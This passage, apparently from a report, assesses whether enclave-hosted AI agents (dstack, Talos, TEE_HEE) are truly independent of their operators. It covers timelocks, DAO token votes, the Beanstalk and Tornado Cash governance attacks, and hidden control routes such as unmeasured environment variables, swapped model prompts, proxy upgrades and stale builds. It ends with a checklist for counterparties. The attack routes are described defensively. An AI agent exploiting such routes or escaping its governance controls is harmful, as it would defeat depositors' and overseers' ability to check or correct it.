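When a veto needs 10 of 13 signers, bribing 13 − 10 + 1 = 4 of them is enough to prevent it. If the veto needed all 13, one bribe would be enough. A high threshold is therefore a disadvantage when the signers' job is to block updates, although it is an advantage when their job is to approve them. L2BEAT concluded that the arrangement did not deserve Stage 1.

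In *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) proposes letting any single member delay withdrawals by one or two weeks, in case six of the eight members can't sign quickly enough to fix a critical bug. The delay would stop a thief from leaving with stolen funds, but it could also hold up honest users trying to escape an unwanted upgrade.

The standards are still disputed. L2BEAT has proposed that a Stage 1 network should stay safe even if its council never acts again. *Feedback and Counterproposal on L2Beat's Stage 1 Requirements Proposed Update*, a response on the Starknet rollup's forum, argues that this requirement belongs at Stage 2 and proposes moving long exit windows to a new Stage 3.

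Enclave systems may get their own scale. *ERC-TBA* announces a draft Ethereum standard for connecting enclaves to blockchains. Its developers call the standard ERC-733. The announcement mentions a security framework with Stages 0 to 3 but doesn't define the stages. It also mentions more than 35 existing implementations, including dstack and Lit Protocol. According to Canvas' *TEE Foundations*, no enclave network has reached even the maturity of a Stage 2 rollup.

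### The objection that exit windows protect too little

In *Beyond Stage 2*, Tom Lehman argues that even a system with a 30-day exit window is much weaker than one that nobody can stop or forcibly change. Lehman co-founded Facet, a rollup of the latter kind, and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is detailed enough to judge on its merits.

Lehman estimates that withdrawing one asset to Ethereum during a mass exit would cost $30. If three million users each held ten assets, they would pay a total of $900 million to leave, while an attacker would pay one small fee to start the hostile upgrade. The attacker could then demand slightly less than the cost of leaving, and users would save money by paying. A mass exit would also be slow. By the same figures, the 30 million withdrawals would fill every Ethereum block for about two weeks, so the time a user needs to withdraw, *w*,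 depends on how many other people are leaving.

Users' own contracts may also keep them from leaving in time. If a contract releases someone's tokens once a week, a 30-day window can shrink to about 23 days, and a contract that pays out quarterly may leave no window at all. Perpetual futures, which are open-ended bets on a price, depend on continuous payments between traders, and nobody can fairly pause them and resume them elsewhere. For tokens created on the rollup itself, Ethereum holds no reserve that their owners could withdraw.

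L2BEAT's ratings have a narrower aim than Lehman's criticism assumes. They measure the extra trust that users must place in a rollup's operators, and L2BEAT assumes that users have accepted the limits of the tokens and applications they choose. That is sensible for a rating, but it does not help someone whose tokens stay locked until after the upgrade. Lehman reports two answers on tokens created on rollups. Buterin suggests creating tokens on Ethereum first. Hayden Adams, who created the exchange protocol Uniswap, replies that most tokens will start on rollups because it is cheaper, and says that users can still withdraw them if the rollup fails. Lehman thinks Adams is right about the cost but mostly wrong about the withdrawals.

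A different reply is that unstoppable systems may be unsafe. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* (2025) stresses that the stages measure decentralisation, and that a team can easily launch a very unsafe Stage 2 network if nobody has audited its contracts properly. Buterin likewise says that moving to Stage 2 too early is a mistake, especially if it diverts effort from making the proof system more reliable. Lehman accepts that the drawbacks of an unstoppable system may outweigh the benefits for some users.

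Two networks reached Stage 2 without a delay on updates. Facet describes its exit window as infinite because nobody can upgrade its contracts. Aztec, a rollup for private transactions, qualified in June 2026 after a vote revoked ownership of its main contract and so made the code permanent, according to The Defiant's *Aztec Reaches L2Beat Stage 2 After Governance Revokes Rollup Contract Ownership*. These two cases are weak evidence that a team willing to wait 30 days for each update may prefer to give up updates altogether.

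The strength of the objection depends on what the agent does. The cost of leaving matters little if a few hundred people have deposits with an agent on one blockchain. Locked positions are a much bigger problem, because escrow, lending and trading all tie up money, and they are among the obvious jobs for an agent with a wallet.

### What a delay cannot protect

Money is safe once it has moved to an address that the agent's keys cannot control, but a secret cannot be moved out of reach in this way. Suppose a user has given an agent their medical records and then sees a hostile build in the queue. They can ask the current, honest version to delete the records, but even if it does, the host may have copied the encrypted disk earlier. A new dstack build receives the same disk key, so the hostile build could open that copy. The attack that Zhou and Yin call the stealthy deployer therefore still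 works against a user who had a month's warning.

A delay protects only secrets that people have not yet shared with the agent. To protect secrets it already holds, the first version of the agent needs a way to make old data unreadable. It could keep the data only in memory, or encrypt each person's records with a key that the person supplies each session and the agent then deletes.

Users also cannot exit some positions before an update takes effect. A person who lends money through an agent for 90 days cannot demand it back when a change appears in the queue. They might sell the loan, but buyers can read the queue too and will pay less for a loan that a hostile program may soon administer.

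A delay gives people time to leave before an update takes effect, but the agent still can't escape its operator. For example, an agent might have a popular X account and some money it has earned. When a hostile update becomes public, followers can stop reading and depositors can withdraw, but the new code still takes over the account, the earnings and the name when the delay ends. This hardly matters to depositors who have taken their money out. People who valued the agent because no person was steering it lose what they valued, even with advance notice.

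A developer could program the agent to send its earnings to a permanent contract whenever an unwanted build enters the queue. Somebody would still have to decide which builds are unwanted, because an agent that did this for every build would send away its earnings whenever a routine repair was queued.

### A guarantee that moves forward each day

Because a delay gives notice of each change, an outsider can always work out how long the present code is guaranteed to stay in control. With no faster route available to the operator:

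guaranteed until = the earlier of (today + D) and (the first date on which a queued change can apply)

With a 30-day delay and no update scheduled, the agent's code on 1 March is guaranteed not to change before 31 March. On 2 March, the guarantee extends to 1 April, and it keeps extending by a day every day until the operator schedules an update. If that happens on 10 March, the end date stays fixed at 9 April. Once the new code takes effect, the guarantee starts extending again, now for code that people have had a month to read.

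The delay makes the agent independent of its operator, but only for a limited, rolling period. When no update is queued, the operator can promise 30 days of independence to anyone who arrives, whether today or tomorrow, but the delay alone doesn't let it promise 31. Somebody who arrives on 4 April, when an update is already queued, gets five days. An operator who wants to describe such an agent accurately should publish the current end date instead of just calling the agent independent.

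## Updates decided by token holders

Signers and timelocks leave the choice of an agent's code with a small group, even if everyone else gets notice of changes. Some projects give that choice to anyone who holds their token. Under token-holder governance, holders vote on proposals, and each vote counts in proportion to the number of tokens the voter has. Most DAOs work this way.

Token voting can end an operator's control over an agent, but the agent remains under human control because the voters can still replace its code. Projects sometimes advertise an agent that no human controls when they have at most removed the operator's control.

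### From a proposal to the approved-code list

Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, describe the usual path of a decision from discussion to execution. For a dstack agent whose approved-code list belongs to a governance contract, it would go roughly like this:

1. Someone publishes the new code for discussion and then submits a formal proposal. The contract accepts the proposal only if its author commands a minimum number of votes, called the proposal threshold. The proposal contains the exact transaction to carry out, here a call that adds the new compose hash to the agent's list.
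2. The contract works out each address's voting power, usually as it stood at a particular moment. Holders can vote themselves or delegate, which gives their votes to somebody else while they keep the tokens.
3. Holders and delegates vote over several days.
4. The contract counts the votes. The proposal passes if it has a majority and meets the quorum, the minimum number of votes for a valid result.
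5. Once any timelock has run, somebody executes the transaction. The hash joins the list, and the key service will give the agent's keys to the new build.

The vote controls the code only if the governance contract, or a timelock that obeys it, owns the list. Many DAOs vote on a website instead because it costs less, and a person then has to carry out the result. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes two DAOs, Illuvium and ParagonsDAO, that elect their councils this way. After an election, the outgoing members have to transfer the multisignature wallet to the new ones. If such a wallet owned an agent's list, the wallet's signers would approve the code, and the vote would only be advisory.

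*Verifiable Off-Chain Governance* (Hartnell and Battaglia, 2024) suggests keeping governance keys in an enclave that signs only when attested code approves. That could enforce an off-chain vote without relying on signers. But somebody must be able to repair the vote-counting program too, and whoever can replace it can approve any version of the agent.

The operator may also have an advantage before voting starts. A high proposal threshold keeps out spam, but an outsider who finds a bug may then need a large holder's support to propose a fix. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) found that the proposal author's own choice, an option's stance and its position on the ballot all correlate with how people vote. An operator that writes most of the proposals may benefit from this even if it owns few tokens.

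### Winning with 12% of the tokens

Suppose an agent's project has issued 100 million tokens. The operator and its allies hold 12 million and propose a build that favours the operator. Holders of another 10 million tokens vote, all of them against. The operator's share of the vote is

12 ÷ (12 + 10) = 54.5%

A 4% quorum requires 4 million votes, and the operator has 12 million. The build therefore passes even though the operator owns only 12% of the tokens and every other voter opposed it.

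In general, let *T* be the total number of tokens, *H* the operator's votes, *V* the votes against, and *q* the quorum as a fraction of *T*. Then:

the operator wins without outside support if H > V and H ≥ qT

The holders of 78 million tokens did not vote. The proposal would have failed if the holders of slightly more than 2 million of those tokens had voted against it. The operator therefore cannot be certain of winning without more than half of all the tokens that can vote. But a counterparty who relies on this uncertainty needs strangers to notice the proposal, understand it and vote in time. By Ingham and Lovett's criterion, such a scattered group has little power to stop the operator. It is safer to count the operator as a sufficient coalition whenever it has more votes than are likely to be cast against it.

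Malicious proposals do sometimes meet opposition. Pahari and colleagues recount that Indexed Finance's DAO nearly lost its treasury to one because few people were voting. After a prominent member raised the alarm, voters defeated it at the last minute.

The result also depends on which tokens can vote and who casts their votes:

| Change to the starting case | Votes for the build | Votes against | Share in favour |
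|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 million | 10 million | 54.5% |
| Absent holders have delegated 6 million votes to an opponent | 12 million | 16 million | 42.9% |
| Absent holders have delegated 6 million votes to the operator's ally | 18 million | 10 million | 64.3% |
| 5 million of the operator's tokens are unvested and cannot vote | 7 million | 10 million | 41.2% |
| The same, but the operator borrows 4 million tokens | 11 million | 10 million | 52.4% |

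#### Unvested and borrowed tokens

Projects often release tokens to staff and investors over several years, a process called vesting. Vesting limits the operator's voting power only if the contract blocks voting with unvested tokens, and only until those tokens vest. In the example, an operator that would lose a vote today could win one once its other 5 million tokens vest, so a counterparty should compare the vesting schedule with the promise's duration.

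Pahari and colleagues found that unvested tokens could vote in 5 of the 48 DAOs they studied. One of these was Shutter DAO, which elects the signers of an emergency wallet. There, 23.1% of all tokens were registered to vote, although only 21.2% of all tokens were outside the treasury and fully vested.

A borrower can vote with tokens and then return them, so the lender bears the loss if their price falls afterwards. Someone who buys tokens for a single vote can also avoid the loss if they sell before the price falls. Pahari and colleagues describe a user of the lending service Aave who bought a large number of tokens and held them only for the duration of two votes. They also cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs. In 10 of these, the attacker bought enough tokens on the open market to win.

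Some DAOs guard against this by keeping out short-term buyers. They require voters to stake their tokens, which means locking them in a contract for a set period. None of the DAOs in the sample that required staking had suffered such an attack. But people dislike locking up their money, sometimes for as long as four years, so many let an intermediary do it for them. They receive a tradable substitute and most of the income, while the intermediary gets the votes. As a result, one intermediary, Convex, holds 53% of the voting power in the exchange protocol Curve, and another, Aura, holds 65% in Balancer.

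#### A quorum that the operator cannot meet

A project can set the quorum above the operator's holding. If the quorum is 15 million votes and only votes in favour count towards it, the operator, with 12 million votes, needs at least 3 million more from outsiders to approve a build. This rule works much like requiring an outside signature.

If votes against also count toward the same quorum, opponents can help a build pass by voting against it. The operator's 12 million votes would fall short on their own. But if the holders of 10 million tokens vote against the build, the total rises to 22 million, the quorum is met, and the operator wins.

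The stricter rule also makes repairs harder. If outsiders can usually gather only 10 million votes, they cannot approve a repair without the operator's votes. The operator could no longer impose code, but in practice it could block repairs.

### How concentrated real votes are

The 22% turnout in the example is high by the standards of real DAOs. Madhwal and colleagues selected 54 DAOs with usable records and a traded token from all the organisations on Tally, a platform for blockchain votes. In October 2026, average turnout on recent proposals in the median DAO was 4.3% of the token supply. If outsiders voted 4.3 million tokens against the operator in the example, its 12 million would be 74% of the vote.

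Delegation does not seem to have spread power widely. In the 52 DAOs with suitable data, the largest delegate held a median of 42% of all delegated votes, and the top ten held 98%. Madhwal and colleagues could calculate how many delegates it takes to meet the quorum in 38 DAOs. In 24 of these, the largest delegate could meet it alone, though other voters could still outvote that delegate.

Pahari and colleagues chose their 48 DAOs differently, from those with the largest treasuries on Ethereum. They examined who held the tokens in September 2025. The ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power in 39 of the DAOs. In the 36 DAOs that require holders to register before voting, holders had registered an average of only 21% of eligible tokens.

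Many of the other tokens are held on exchanges or in lending services. Exchanges could vote with their customers' tokens. Binance registered to vote in Uniswap's DAO in 2022, then withdrew after a public outcry and called the registration a mistake. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) notes that exchanges have never used these votes. It also cites an analysis of 342 DAOs in which voters with more than 5% of a proposal's total vote held 76.2% of the voting power.

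Older figures from the lending protocol Compound show the same pattern. Compound had more than 165,000 token holders, but according to Hartnell and Battaglia, about 20% of delegated tokens were used to vote in 2024, and about 13 delegates could decide the outcome.

These figures describe addresses, which makes them hard to apply to a particular operator. One person may control several addresses, so control could be more concentrated than it looks. A large delegate may also have no connection to the operator. If an agent's biggest voter is a hostile competitor of the operator, the agent may be quite independent of the operator but depend heavily on that competitor. Concentration therefore indicates how few people a counterparty has to trust, but a counterparty interested in operator independence also needs to know who those people are.

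The operator has an advantage here because a project's founders decide at the start how to distribute its tokens. They usually reserve some for the treasury, the team and early investors. The treasury's tokens should not be used to vote, but Pahari and colleagues found that those of the Ethereum Name Service could be.

Better delegation might help. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) uses discussions from 14 DAOs to explore matching holders with delegates who share their interests. Pahari and colleagues suggest letting a holder divide votes among several delegates. 0x was the only DAO in their sample that allowed this, and the only one where delegation made voting power less concentrated.

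### Valid votes that installed harmful rules

In two well-known attacks, a governance contract followed its own rules and put an attacker in control.

Beanstalk was an Ethereum project that issued a coin meant to keep a value of one dollar. People who deposited assets received votes. In April 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal whose code would send the project's assets to the attacker. Under an emergency rule, a two-thirds vote could pass and execute a proposal as soon as it had been public for 24 hours. The next day, the attacker took out about $1 billion in flash loans, which a borrower has to repay within the same blockchain transaction. In that transaction, the attacker deposited the money, received more than two thirds of the votes, executed the proposal and repaid the loans. Beanstalk lost about $182 million.

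The 24-hour wait did not help because it came before the vote passed. Anyone could have read the proposal, but the attacker didn't have enough votes to pass it until the moment it took effect. For an agent, the delay *D* has to start after approval, when everyone knows the new code will take effect.

Many governance contracts now prevent the flash-loan attack by counting only tokens that voters held at an earlier moment, but somebody can still borrow tokens for a week.

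The May 2023 attack on Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments, relied on legitimate voters approving the attacker's proposal. The attacker said the proposal used the same logic as an earlier one that had passed, but it also contained a function that let the attacker delete its code. After token holders approved it, the attacker used that function and placed different code at the same blockchain address. The governance contract ran the replacement, which gave the attacker about 1.2 million votes, compared with about 700,000 held by legitimate voters.

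The attacker now had a permanent majority of the votes. Token holders recovered control only because the attacker proposed giving it back. When a token vote can change its own rules, one bad vote may therefore be enough for token holders to lose control permanently. However, the attacker could not take the money in Tornado Cash's main deposit pools, because nobody, including the token holders, could change the pools' code.

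Ethereum has since made this particular trick impossible by restricting when a contract can delete its own code. Even without that change, a vote on an agent's compose hash would have been safer, unless the compose file identified a container image by a label that can be moved to a different image. Voters would then have approved a reference whose contents someone else could change, much as they did at Tornado Cash.

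### Talos and its council

Talos is an AI agent that invests a cryptocurrency treasury on Arbitrum, an Ethereum rollup, and issues its own token. The team behind the company Empyreal built it as a project of Onchain Labs, a collaboration between the Arbitrum Foundation and Offchain Labs. Arbitrum presents Talos as an attempt at the first fully autonomous treasury. Oasis, which supplies its enclave technology, says in *Multichain Wallet Control for Agents* that users no longer need to trust the team not to misuse the agent's keys, because the enclave generates the keys and they never leave it.

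That may be true of the keys themselves, but someone can still change the code that uses them. According to Oasis' *Talos*, trusted developers propose new strategies or functions. The Talos Council must approve every change of strategy by voting in restricted polls on X, and a multisignature wallet enforces the result. New code also goes through multisignature approval, with comments from delegates, before developers implement it.

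Outsiders can suggest changes. In AlphaGrowth's *The Future of Autonomous Protocols with Talos, Arbitrum & Oasis*, a recorded discussion from August 2025, an Arbitrum Foundation employee describes submitting a proposal as an individual. Token holders have an indirect role. They delegate their votes to the Council, and only those who stake and delegate receive staking rewards, according to an explainer from the same month reposted by MEXC. These rewards probably raise participation, but they also encourage people to delegate for the income, as many Convex users do.

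For an independence test, Talos is more like an agent whose code a group of signers controls than one whose code the token holders control directly. A poll on X cannot add a build to the approved-code list, so enough signers acting together can approve new code whatever the poll's result. Oasis does not name the signers or say how many have to sign. If Empyreal, the operator, and its allies control enough of the signing keys, Empyreal can replace Talos's code even though it has never seen the agent's private key.

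In the AlphaGrowth discussion, the founder of Talos defends the small council, saying that people do not want to vote on everything and that asking everyone can take weeks. The founder prefers a few visible leaders with reputations to lose, joined over time by elected delegates. This is a reasonable way to run a project whose model and tools change every few months, but it means that most token holders will not review the code.

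The plan is for Talos eventually to write and approve its own upgrades. In August 2025, the founder said this was for the future and that the Council would control upgrades until then, perhaps behind a timelock. Oasis, writing after its technology had gone live in Talos, lists delayed execution of critical changes as a safeguard but doesn't say how long the delay is. Oasis still describes a self-writing protocol as the "endgame" and says that Talos requires significant human oversight. The reposted explainer, however, lists self-upgrades as something Talos can already do inside its enclave, which fits poorly with developers submitting each change by hand. The August 2025 accounts and the undated ones from Oasis and Arbitrum don't show whether Talos is still running in December 2026.

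### The case for letting token holders decide

Defenders of token voting can point to a public process, wide ownership and voters who have money at stake.

The public process improves on a developer signing updates privately, because everyone can see each proposal and its result on the blockchain. The warning at Indexed Finance came in time because somebody was watching. Delegates can also specialise, so a good one may review code more carefully than thousands of casual voters would. But the Tornado Cash proposal was also public, and voters still approved it. Voting on a compose hash is harder still, because each voter would have to review the build as carefully as a good signer does. Many will trust the developer's summary instead, and if the developer is the operator, their votes add little protection.

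Thousands of people may own a token while two or three delegates decide the votes. The agent can still be independent of its operator if those delegates have no ties to the operator, but the number of token holders is not evidence that they have none.

Someone who owns a large share of a project loses a lot if a hostile build destroys its reputation. Whether this deters an attack depends on how much the agent holds. Suppose each of the 100 million tokens is worth $0.20, so that all of them are worth $20 million and the operator's 12 million are worth $2.4 million. If the agent holds $50 million of other people's deposits, the operator could steal them, lose its entire investment and still make a large profit. Even if every token holder took part and all their tokens became worthless, together they would gain $30 million. If the deposits were only $2 million, the operator would have more to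 lose than to gain.

Token holders can also profit at the depositors' expense without stealing anything. An honest majority might vote for a build that doubles the agent's fees, since it might raise the token's price, and depositors who own no tokens cannot vote against it.

Token votes can also delay or block an urgent repair to the agent. Dune reports that a proposal in Arbitrum's DAO takes about five weeks to be executed if all goes smoothly, and often much longer. In 11 of the 54 DAOs that Madhwal and colleagues studied, the quorum was larger than the total number of delegated votes, so no proposal could pass until more people delegated. Some DAOs therefore have an emergency council like those of the rollups, and the operator may find it easier to influence its members than to win a token vote.

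An operator can make a token vote more credible by locking its own tokens in a contract that cannot vote, although the operator could still hold other tokens under different addresses. Giving depositors a veto over new builds would more directly address their conflict with token holders. The veto would have to count only deposits made before the proposal appeared, because votes at Beanstalk also came from deposits, and the attacker borrowed the funds to make them.

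## Routes to control outside the approval of new code

Token votes, signers and timelocks all govern which code may receive an agent's keys. Without changing the list of approved code, an operator may still be able to steer the agent, change the model that makes its decisions, or obtain its keys. A counterparty therefore has to inspect everything else the agent depends on as well as the list.

### Inputs that the measurement does not fix

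A measurement covers what an enclave loads at launch, but most agents also read other data as they start and run. Two consultants from zkSecurity (2025) examined parts of dstack between 26 May and 13 June 2025. At that time, the host gave each virtual machine up to five files at startup, and the measurement covered two of them:

| File | Contents | Measured? |
|---|---|---|
| app-compose.json | Containers, startup script, names of permitted environment variables | Yes |
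| .instance-info | Identifiers of the application and the machine | Yes |
| .encrypted-env | Values of the environment variables | No |
| .user-config | Optional settings for the application | No |
| .sys-config.json | Addresses of the key service, gateway and container registry | No |

Encryption hides the environment values from the host but does not prove who wrote them. The developer encrypts them with the application's public key, which the host can also fetch from the key service. zkSecurity found that a host could therefore substitute its own values for any variable that app-compose.json permits. The dstack developers planned to add authentication, which would protect a developer from a dishonest host but not a counterparty from the operator, who is usually the person entitled to set the values.

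Suppose the escrow agent reads a variable called REVIEW_INSTRUCTIONS and adds the text to its language model's prompt. On day 4 the operator changes the text to favour the seller in close cases, then restarts the machine. The compose hash stays the same, so the key service releases the keys and the next attestation looks normal.

Some variables are dangerous in almost any application. A 2026 change to Phala's documentation (Leechael, *docs*) lists root access settings, which give full control of a machine, among the variables that the default startup script uses. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a similar problem in WhatsApp's enclaves, which loaded environment values after the measurement, so a malicious insider could have run extra code while the attestation still passed. Meta now validates these values strictly.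 A counterparty should read the list of permitted names, which the measurement does cover, and check what the code does with each one.

Developers can make such settings visible. A dstack application can hash its prompt and settings at startup and add the hash to a measurement register, so a later attestation shows whether they have changed. *TEE service governance and provisioning framework* proposes a blockchain contract that records the hash of each application's configuration separately from its approved code. A counterparty then also has to find out who can change that record.

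An agent's memory can't have a fixed hash because it changes as the agent works, so the agent's independence depends on who can write to that memory. If the operator runs the database, it can insert a false record that the buyer agreed to a late delivery. Keeping the memory on the enclave's encrypted disk prevents direct edits, but the operator can still send the agent messages, as any user can. Those messages are compatible with independence unless the agent gives them more authority than other users' messages.

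Someone can also gain control of the agent through the files it downloads. After the audit, the dstack developers agreed to require production applications to identify container images by hash. Yet examples in Phala's documentation use the movable label "latest", even for the key service. Another example starts a language model by name without specifying a version. If the publisher puts new weights under that name, the agent may load them at its next restart. The measured code therefore needs to include a hash for each download and reject any file that does not match.

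### A model on somebody else's servers

Many agents send queries to a model that another company runs. The agent's attestation then covers its own program but not the model. That company can replace the model or change its system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's text) without any approval on the blockchain.

Under the earlier test, the provider alone is a sufficient coalition, with no delay. The operator's claim that the agent is independent fails if the operator runs the model or can tell the provider what to serve. If the provider is an unrelated company, the agent may still be independent of its operator, but its decisions depend on the provider. The operator may also own the account the agent uses to reach the model, so a counterparty should check which settings the account holder can change.

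Changing the system prompt alone can alter behaviour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of the chatbot Grok on X received a version with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 model endpoints, the addresses where programs send requests, for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the first piece of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. They could not confirm the causes, because two of the providers they contacted did not reply and two others would not share details.

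Even a dated model name may not always refer to the same system. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) tested this in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, using an identifier that OpenAI returns with each reply to describe the system behind it. They collected identifiers from 69,600 replies between March and May 2026, using one fixed prompt and six model names. The most stable dated version returned 37 different identifiers.

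The model may not have changed as often as its identifier, because different hardware or serving software can also change the identifier. One dated version of GPT-4o returned 129 identifiers in those two months, but Chauvin and colleagues had detected no change in its output during the second half of 2025. The identifier is therefore a poor way to tell whether the same model is still answering.

Tests of behaviour can help detect whether a provider has substituted a different model. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by which tool it picks when several would do the job equally well. Its test distinguished all 630 pairs of models compared. When a provider added its own system prompt to the correct model, the test wrongly reported a substitution in 7% of cases, against 67% and 53% for two tests based on text. This tolerance of added prompts is useful for identifying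 a model, but the test will usually miss a system prompt written to steer the agent.

*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for detecting providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. Such tests compare many replies, but a dishonest provider might need to alter only the one that decides who receives the 30 ether. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a stronger safeguard, in which the provider runs the model in an enclave and signs each reply with a key tied to the exact weights and settings. An agent could then reject replies from any other model, but only if the provider offers this service.

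### The system image and the key service

An agent's program runs on an operating system that somebody else usually maintains. zkSecurity's most serious finding was that dstack used a firmware build designed to trust the hypervisor, although the enclave is supposed to protect the application from the hypervisor. The production image also contained a remote management program. A malicious host that managed to start it could have gained full control. The developers switched to a different firmware build and removed the management program.

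zkSecurity rated one of the audit's 14 findings high, seven medium, four low and two informational. The developers changed code to fix several, but answered others, including those about movable image labels and unmeasured files, with documentation. The consultants did not include the blockchain contracts in their list of components, and they recommended further audits.

Phala's *dstack Security Update* (2026) reports two further flaws in the library for verifying attestations. The library did not confirm the identity of the Quoting Enclave, which signs attestations, so it might have accepted one signed by an unauthorised enclave. It also reported outdated firmware without rejecting it. Phala fixed both problems, found no evidence that anyone had exploited them, and told dstack users to upgrade to version 0.5.6. A counterparty should therefore check the versions of the system image and the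 verification software, and whether the key service still accepts older images.

The key service needs the same scrutiny because it can derive every application's keys. In the simpler design by Zhou and colleagues, where every server holds the root key, anyone who can approve a new key-service build can approve one that reveals that key, without changing the agent's own list of approved code. Phala's signers, for example, hold this power over the system beneath Lit's service.

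The key service also has to check the right contract. Phala's example gives it the addresses of two contracts and of a server that reports what the blockchain contains. If the measured compose file contains all three addresses, changing any of them changes the hash, but if they come from a separate environment file, somebody could redirect the key service without changing its code. Even if the server's address is fixed, the key service could act on false data from the server unless it verifies that data.

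An agent might also get its keys from a fake key service that the operator controls. The genuine dstack service uses its root key to sign each application's signing key, so a counterparty can use that signature to check where the key came from.

A buyer's messages can pass through a gateway before they reach the agent. According to *PASS* (2026), dstack's gateway decrypts web traffic inside an enclave, so a hostile gateway build could presumably read or alter the buyer's instructions. The buyer should find out who approves gateway builds, or use a connection whose encryption ends inside the agent's own enclave.

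### An approval contract that can be replaced

The rules for approving code may themselves be replaceable. Phala's upgrade instructions cover contracts that use a proxy, a permanent contract that stores the data and forwards each call to a second contract containing the rules. The proxy's administrator can call the function upgradeTo to switch the proxy to a contract with different rules.

The key service then asks the same address as before whether a hash is approved, but the new rules may say yes to every hash. They may also remove a timelock or make the operator the sole owner. If an agent's list has a 14-day timelock but the operator can replace the rules at once, the delay that matters is

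D = min(14 days, 0 days) = 0

An owner who gives up control of the list but keeps control of the proxy keeps almost all of their power. Phala says that the proxy's administrator must be the governance wallet, never an ordinary single-key account, and that contract upgrades must go through the timelock. A counterparty can look up the current rules and the administrator on the blockchain. If the administrator is another contract, the counterparty has to keep tracing control until they find the people who can act.

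Making a contract replaceable can still serve a legitimate purpose. In a 2026 security update, Phala told application owners to upgrade their approval contracts if they wanted to reject outdated firmware.

### Old versions left on the list

Developers often have a good reason to approve two versions at once. Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Upgrade Governance* (2025) considers services that run many copies of the same program and update them gradually. If the verifier accepted only the new version, every copy still waiting for its update would fail verification. The recommended sequence is:

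1. Before deployment begins, add the new version to the accepted list.
2. Update the copies gradually while accepting both versions.
3. If the rollout succeeds, remove the old version. If it fails, remove the new one and return to the old.

The overlap is supposed to end, but Phala treats removing the old measurements as optional, and its procedure for reverting the key service relies on them still being registered. Suppose version 1 of the escrow agent accepts forged test results and version 2 fixes this. While both versions remain on the list, an operator who hosts the machine can restart version 1 and submit a forged result without any signer's approval.

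While the old and new versions are both approved, the agent is only as safe as the less safe one. A counterparty can reconstruct the full list of approved versions from the contract's public record. The operator should state when the old version will lose approval.

An agent that runs on one machine has less need for its old and new versions to overlap. Phala estimates that updating an application on Google's cloud causes two to three minutes of downtime, which many agents could tolerate. The operator may still want to keep the old version for a few days in case the new one fails, but it should disclose this before anyone deposits money.

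### Backup keys and recovery

Administrators who hold backup shares of a master secret can restore an agent after all its machines fail, but they could also combine the shares in secret. If any *t* shares are enough, an operator that controls *m* of them can do this alone if

m ≥ t

The holders may have combined their shares before the promised period began. Replacing a holder does not solve this, because the old shares can still reconstruct the old secret. The agent would have to create new keys and move its money to a new wallet.

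A counterparty should therefore ask who has ever held a share, how many shares are needed, and what the secret unlocks. *TEE service governance and provisioning framework* also lets a running machine pass the secret to an approved new one, so nobody has to hold a share. However, this method cannot recover the secret if all the machines stop.

Some agents hand control to a person if the enclave stops responding. This is risky when the operator hosts the machine, because the operator can unplug it or block its network connection. If recovery begins after three days without a response, the operator of a 10-day escrow could have the money on day 3. The bitcoin wallet described earlier has the same weakness, with a wait of only about 24 hours. A safer recovery rule returns deposits to the people who made them. The counterparty needs to know what triggers recovery, who can make that happen, and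 who receives control.

TEE_HEE's original code included a way for its makers to regain control. The agent launched on 29 October 2024, according to Phala's *truth of AI Agent*. Nous Research describes how the agent's enclave changed the passwords of its email and X accounts, removed any linked phone number and connected apps, and ended existing sessions. This closed the usual ways for the makers to regain the X account until the program released the credentials to them after seven days, as planned. The release required no update, so the measurement would have been the same before and after it. The makers disclosed the release, and also that they trusted an outside service, OpenRouter, to run the model faithfully.

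### Disclosed and undisclosed routes

An operator that discloses a route to control can claim only a narrower form of independence for its agent. TEE_HEE's makers could accurately promise that they could not take over its X account for seven days, but not for a month. Similarly, an operator that can change an agent's prompt may still promise that it cannot take the agent's keys, if no prompt can make the agent reveal them.

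If an undisclosed route lets the operator do something it said it could not do, its claim is false, even if it never uses the route. The operator may have left the route open by mistake, such as by copying an insecure example or overlooking an old build on the list. An honest mistake may deserve less blame, but it still puts the counterparty's money at risk.

A useful disclosure of a route to control states who can use it, what they can do with it, and when. Publishing the source code is not adequate disclosure if the recovery routine is buried in it and the agent's website says that nobody can ever take control. *RFC*, a proposal for a web-hosting platform built on dstack, is a good example of disclosure. It states that the platform does not yet connect its machines to a blockchain registry, so the evidence for the operator's identity is weaker. The platform's verification tool has to mention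 this gap in every verdict.

### A checklist for counterparties

The order of the checks matters because the later ones mean little if the earlier ones fail. Someone who cannot do the technical checks can ask an auditor independent of the operator to do them.

1. **Claim.** Write down what the operator promises to be unable to do, for how long, and with what exceptions.
2. **Machine.** Request a fresh attestation, check the firmware, and find out who has physical access to the hardware.
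3. **Keys.** Confirm that the agent's keys came from its own enclave or the genuine key service, and that nobody imported them.
4. **Code.** Read every build on the approved list, including old ones, and check that each container image has a fixed hash.
5. **Inputs.** List the environment values, prompts, memory and downloads that can affect the agent, and identify who can change each one.
6. **Model.** Find out where the model runs, who can replace it or its system prompt, and who controls the account.
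7. **Lower layers.** Check the versions of the system image, key service and gateway, and who can approve new ones.
8. **Contracts.** Trace the owner of each approval contract and the administrator of any proxy, then look for pending changes.
9. **Recovery.** Ask about backup shares, password resets, planned releases of credentials, and what happens if the agent goes silent.
10. **Fastest route.** For each route the operator could use alone, note how soon it could break the promise. If any of them works before the deal ends, ask the operator to close it, shorten the deal, or keep the money out of the agent.

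## Updates limited by rules fixed in advance

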